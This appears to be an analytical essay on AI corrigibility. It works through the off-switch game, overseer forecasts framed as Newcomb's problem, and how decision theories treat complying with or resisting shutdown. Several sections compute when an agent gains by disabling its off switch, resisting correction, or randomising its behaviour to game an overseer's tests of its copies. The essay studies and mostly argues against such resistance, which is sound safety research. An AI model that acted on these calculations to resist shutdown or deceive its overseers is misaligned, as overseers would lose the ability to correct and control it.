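Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled an agent that wants whatever its overseer wants but isn't sure what that is. It is considering an action worth *U* to the overseer, and it has three options:

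- act at once and bypass the overseer, which yields *U*
- switch itself off, which yields 0
- propose the action and wait, after which the overseer either allows it (*U*) or switches the agent off (0)

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 10% chance that it is worth −50. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. If the overseer knows the true value and chooses rationally, waiting for the overseer's decision yields 10 in the good case and 0 in the bad one, for an expected value of 9. The agent should wait, even though it is 90% sure that the overseer will approve.

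In general, the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

Δ = the smaller of P(*U* > 0) × E[*U* given *U* > 0] and P(*U* < 0) × E[−*U* given *U* < 0]

The first term is what the agent would lose by switching itself off when the action is good, and the second is what it would lose by acting when the action is bad. Here they are 9 and 5, so Δ = 5. Neither term can be negative, so the agent never loses by waiting for a rational overseer, and it gains whenever it thinks the action could be good or bad.

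This agent can predict that it will comply with a shutdown and still leave the shutdown button alone, because it expects the overseer to shut it down in exactly the cases where it would want to stop. If lightning triggered the button half the time instead, waiting would be worth only 0.5 × 4 = 2, and the agent would act at once.

### When the agent stops waiting

An agent that is certain an action is worth 10 gains nothing from the overseer's opinion. If the overseer would wrongly reject the action 1% of the time, waiting is worth 9.9, so the agent acts without waiting. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) calls a goal "settled" when the agent sees no possible need to correct either the goal or its own way of pursuing it. Clark argues that an agent with a settled goal of human welfare would have no reason to get rid of people. But it could still have a reason to make sure they never overrule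 it, for example by making itself indispensable.

The overseer may also be unreliable. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They also consider an overseer who makes more mistakes when less is at stake, and who approves the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/β)). A higher β means more mistakes. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, work out exactly when the agent waits if its beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

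|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

If β is 2 and σ is 4, the agent waits as long as it expects the action to be worth between −4 and 4. If it learns more about what people want and σ falls to 2, it waits only when the expected value is between −1 and 1. An agent may therefore defer less as it learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that an agent with other sources of information might disable the switch first, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

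Designers can't solve this just by keeping the agent unsure about what people want. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that an agent that is too unsure keeps waiting for permission and is too inefficient to be useful. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that an agent might not defer if it doesn't value learning or isn't certain that it would learn what people actually prefer.

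The agent and the overseer may also know different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that a rational agent always defers to a better-informed overseer and never to a less-informed one. One might expect that telling the overseer more would make the agent defer more, but this can backfire. Suppose an agent maintains a shop's website. It knows whether a change is minor or major but not what kind of day it is, and the overseer can't tell which kind of change the agent is proposing. With invented values, and all six cases equally likely:

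| | Ordinary day | Sale day | Audit day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor change | 10 | 10 | −5 |
| Major change | 10 | −8 | −5 |

At first, the overseer knows only whether it is an audit day. The best results come when the agent always waits for approval and the overseer approves everything except on audit days, for an average of 22/6, or about 3.7. Once the overseer also gets the sales calendar, the agent does better to make minor changes without asking. The overseer can then infer that any change the agent proposes is major and block it on sale days, which raises the average to 25/6, or about 4.2. The extra information improves the results, but the agent defers half as often.

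An agent that would defer to its overseer when acting alone may not defer if it predicts that another agent will act without approval. In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, two countries' AI systems detect the same cyber threat. Each gets a payoff of 6 if both wait for their overseers' approval and 3 if both act without it. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. A system that is sure the other will wait should wait too, but it should act if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that the other will act.

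### How much trust does deference need?

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examines when a person should leave decisions to an AI system, but the same mathematics applies to an AI system deferring to a person. If the agent and the overseer share values, the agent should leave *every* decision to the overseer only if it "totally trusts" the overseer, meaning that whenever the agent learns that the overseer expects some quantity to be at least *t*, the agent expects that too. If their values may differ, the agent should do so only if it expects to agree with the overseer's preferences once it learns what the overseer believes and wants.

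Deferring on one kind of decision requires much less. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if it rains, and you think the chance of rain is 50%. A forecaster always says either 60% or 40%, but you think she is so underconfident that it always rains after the first forecast and never after the second. If the ticket costs 0.9, she would refuse it even when her forecast is 60%, whereas you would buy it if you heard that forecast. Still, whatever the price, you can expect to do at least as well on average by letting her decide as by relying on your own 50%. An agent could similarly let its overseer decide about shutdown without trusting the overseer's judgement on everything else.

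*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks safety strictly above the agent's task, so it doesn't rely on the agent being uncertain. That may be safer when an agent is wrongly confident in its own judgement, but such an agent might also learn to doubt itself.

### Judging one's own reasoning from outside

Suppose resisting a correction gains 10 if the agent is right that the correction is a mistake and loses 100 if it is wrong. If the agent is 95% confident, resisting looks worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. But suppose agents that reach this conclusion are right only 30% of the time. Resisting is then worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 100 = −67. It would be worthwhile only if such agents were right more than about 91% of the time.

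One proposal is that an agent should look at its own reasoning from outside, as its programmers would. People already do this. Someone who feels sure that a project will take a week may allow three because her earlier estimates were too short. A politician who sincerely believes he would make a good dictator can ask how often people with that belief have been right. An AI agent might be able to estimate how often it errs without making real mistakes. It could imagine many people whose preferences it knows, simulate itself trying to learn those preferences, and count how often the simulated agent wrongly decides to disable its off switch.

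The agent would have to choose imaginary people who resemble its real overseer and make realistic mistakes. An accurate simulated copy of the agent would also run simulations of its own, which creates a regress. The designers could leave this step out of the copy, but the record would then describe an agent that doesn't check itself. An agent that still wants to resist after checking itself might be right more often, but even if it were right 80% of the time, the expected value of resisting would be 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12.

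The 30% is a credence that the correction is a mistake, given that the agent thinks it is. The agent can't make a correction mistaken by deciding to resist it, so this isn't the self-prediction that transparency is supposed to rule out. Liu and Price's claim is that an agent can't settle what it will do from evidence about itself while it is deciding. The marathon runner's record was different from the 30% because it concerned her own future choices.

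The agent treats one of its own beliefs as data, just as a doctor does when she discovers that her confident diagnoses of a rare disease are usually wrong. She is still asking whether her patient has the disease, but now with better evidence. The agent likewise has better evidence about the correction, as long as it trusts the reasoning that produced the 30% figure.

### An overseer who predicts compliance

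Now suppose that the overseer predicts the agent well but has no special insight into what it should do. Before the agent starts work, the overseer predicts whether it would comply with a shutdown request and gives it more autonomy if so. Autonomy is worth 8 to the agent if the overseer predicted compliance and 1 if not. When a request later arrives, resisting adds 3:

| | Overseer predicted compliance | Overseer predicted resistance |
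|---|---|---|
| Comply | 8 | 1 |
| Resist | 11 | 4 |

This has the structure of Newcomb's problem, as long as the agent doesn't know the forecast. If the overseer is right with probability *r* whatever the agent does, evidential decision theory values the options like this:

- complying: 8*r* + 1 × (1 − *r*) = 1 + 7*r*
- resisting: 4*r* + 11 × (1 − *r*) = 11 − 7*r*

Complying is better when the overseer's accuracy, *r*, is above 10/14, or about 71%. At 90% accuracy, complying is worth 7.3 and resisting is worth 4.7. Causal decision theory recommends resisting at any accuracy, because the forecast is already fixed and resisting adds 3 whichever forecast was made. Neither calculation requires the agent to have a credence that it will comply, so the crowding-out thesis doesn't affect either result.

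Even a perfect predictor can't guarantee that an evidential agent complies. If resisting added more than 7, it would be the better option at every level of accuracy. An agent that complies because it expects to do better that way may stop when it has more to gain by resisting.

A causal agent would still like the overseer to predict that it will comply. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a causal agent facing Newcomb's problem would bind itself to take one box if the binding took effect before the prediction. Here, with 90% accuracy, it would give up as much as 7.3 − 4.7 = 2.6 to bind itself to comply. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) also allows an agent's decision theory to influence the prediction, since a predictor may observe the theory's effects, such as neural activity. A developer can therefore change the prediction by changing how the agent decides before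 the overseer examines it, even if the agent can't change the prediction later.

### Choosing for the copy in the overseer's head

Yudkowsky and Soares applied functional decision theory to Death in Damascus. They compare an agent and its predictor to two distant calculators. Neither affects the other, but both must show 7336 if they work properly and someone enters 6288 + 1048 into each. An overseer who forecasts accurately by modelling the agent's decision procedure is in effect running the same computation as the agent. The agent should therefore ask what would happen if that procedure produced "comply" both in itself and in the overseer's model. With a 90% accurate model, complying is worth 7.3 and resisting is worth 4.7, so the agent complies.

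The theory differs from evidential decision theory when the forecast and the act are merely correlated. In a standard example, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Yudkowsky and Soares think one should smoke, because the lesion contains no model of one's decision. An overseer who based the forecast only on which company made the agent would be more like the lesion. The agent's reasoning wouldn't affect that forecast in any sense, so under the theory the agent should resist.

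Causal theorists object that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that it is fair to punish agents for what they decide, though not for how they reach the decision. That answer is more convincing here than in Newcomb's problem, because an overseer has an obvious reason to give less autonomy to an agent that would resist shutdown, however well the agent reasons. But this shows only that the overseer's policy is sensible. A causal agent can accept the policy and still think resisting is rational once the overseer has made its forecast.

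### Could the agent be the simulation?

Neal favours taking both boxes when the predictor relies on statistics about groups of people, but not when it accurately simulates the chooser's thoughts. If simulated people are conscious, the chooser can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the prediction. She should therefore take one box, assuming she also cares about what the real person gets.

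The same reasoning applies to an overseer who tests a copy of an agent before deploying it. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the copy or the deployed agent. If it is the deployed agent, complying loses 3. If it is the copy, complying leads the overseer to give the deployed agent more autonomy, which gains the deployed agent 7. Complying is therefore better by 0.5 × 7 − 0.5 × 3 = 2, even under causal decision theory. It remains better as long as the agent puts the chance that it is the copy above 30%.

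This reason doesn't apply to an agent that can tell deployment from a test, or to a copy that doesn't care what happens to the deployed agent. Neal also warns that the right choice for an AI might differ from the right choice for a person, partly because it is unclear whether running two identical copies creates one conscious being or two.

Running several simulations can make matters worse. Neal shows that if a predictor runs three and follows the majority, the chooser does slightly better by choosing at random, taking one box with a probability just below 1. In the overseer's version, suppose the deployed agent and each copy independently comply with probability *p*. The chance that at least two of three copies comply is 3*p*² − 2*p*³, so the agent's expected payoff is

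1 + 7(3*p*² − 2*p*³) + 3(1 − *p*)

The agent's expected payoff is highest when it complies with probability *p* = 0.92, where it is 8.11, compared with 8 for always complying. The agent should therefore resist about 8% of the time, since one bad result in three rarely changes the forecast. The overseer can remove this incentive by granting autonomy only if all three copies comply. The payoff is then 1 + 7*p*³ + 3(1 − *p*), which is highest when the agent always complies.

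### What an overseer can learn by watching

An overseer who can't recreate a situation must predict the agent from its past behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that such predictions have limits even when the observer knows the agent's goal, the agent always does what it thinks best, and the agent has learned the exact effects of its actions in training.

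In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, which can be called A and B. In training, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure. Treatment A works for half of these patients and B works for all of them. A hospital then wants to use the AI for patients on another drug, which gives everyone that blood pressure. For the other 60%, the training data don't show how well either treatment would work at the new blood pressure. These are two of the things the AI might believe:

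| | Treatment A helps | Treatment B helps |
|---|---|---|
| A fails for all of the 60%, B works for most | 20% | 80% |
| A works for all of the 60%, B fails for all | 80% | 40% |

Both beliefs fit everything the AI did and saw in training, so nobody can tell from its behaviour which treatment it will choose. An observer can rule out a treatment only if its best case is worse than the other treatment's worst case. If 90% of the patients in training had had the relevant blood pressure, B would help at least 90% of patients, and A would help at most 45% + 10% = 55%. The observer could then be sure the AI wouldn't choose A.

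Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can't rule out any choice if the AI knows that something about blood pressure will change but not how. The limits become wider if the AI has learned a goal that only resembles the intended one, and narrower if the observer has seen the AI in more environments or knows more about what causes what.

These results don't apply to an overseer who can run a copy of the agent in the new situation or inspect the agent's internal workings. But overseers will probably most want to stop an agent in situations they didn't anticipate. Suppose the agent knows that the overseer's accuracy falls to 60% in such cases. Under evidential decision theory, complying is then worth 5.2 and resisting 6.8, so even an evidential agent resists.

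### People who think an AI has predicted them

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four studies of how belief in a predictor affects people. The 1,305 participants faced versions of Newcomb's problem. In the main version, one box held $1, and the other held $3 if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only that box. Otherwise it was empty. The researchers did not tell participants how accurate the AI was, and no AI actually made any predictions.

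In the first study, 41% of participants gave up the certain dollar with the AI, compared with 26% when a random wheel filled the box. In the second, 42% to 45% did so with the AI and 15.3% without it. Across both studies, the AI multiplied the odds of taking one box by 3.39. The third study used everyday scenarios, such as a job interview. People chose the equivalent of one box in 10.6% of cases with no prediction, 26.7% with an AI's prediction and 36.6% with a human expert's, so the effect isn't limited to AI predictions.

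Naito and Shirado think the AI made people reason more evidentially. But taking one box has the higher evidential value only if the predictor is right more than two thirds of the time, and participants put the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average. At that accuracy, taking one box is worth $1.86, compared with $2.14 for taking both. Participants who took one box didn't give significantly higher estimates than those who took both. Some individuals may have thought the AI was more accurate than the average estimate, but evidential reasoning from participants' stated beliefs doesn't seem to explain the whole effect.

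In the fourth study, participants played five rounds and saw the AI's prediction after each one. They increasingly took both boxes when the AI always predicted they would, but their behaviour stayed about the same when it always predicted one box. Overall, the predictions' accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although the AI never changed them. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Another, simpler explanation is that people who kept finding the second box empty had a good reason to start taking the dollar.

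### Should the overseer reveal its forecast?

The overseer in the autonomy example would do better to keep its forecast from an evidential agent. If the agent hears that the overseer predicted compliance, complying is worth 8 and resisting is worth 11. If it hears that the overseer predicted resistance, complying is worth 1 and resisting is worth 4. It resists either way, so only a forecast of resistance can come true once announced. With a 90% accurate overseer, the agent would give up as much as 2.6 in value to avoid hearing the forecast before choosing.

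An agent that follows causal decision theory resists whether or not it hears the overseer's forecast of its decision. An agent that follows functional decision theory could still comply after hearing the forecast, provided the overseer had based it on how the agent would respond to hearing it.

Even if the overseer doesn't disclose its forecast, an agent that can see how much autonomy it has can work out what the overseer predicted, just as Scriven's driver learned what his insurer had predicted when it refused to cover him. The overseer would have to hide the autonomy as well as the forecast, and it is hard to see how an agent could use permissions it doesn't know it has. So this way of getting an evidential agent to comply may rarely work in practice. Secrecy also prevents the agent from pointing out mistakes in the forecast.

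The overseer can more safely share what it knows about whether the agent *should* resist. For example, it could tell the agent that agents in its position who thought a correction was mistaken were right only 30% of the time. Resisting can't make that record false, and in the earlier example, learning it lowers the value of resisting from 4.5 to −67. But like a shutdown request, the record will sway the agent only if the agent and the overseer agree on what counts as a mistake.
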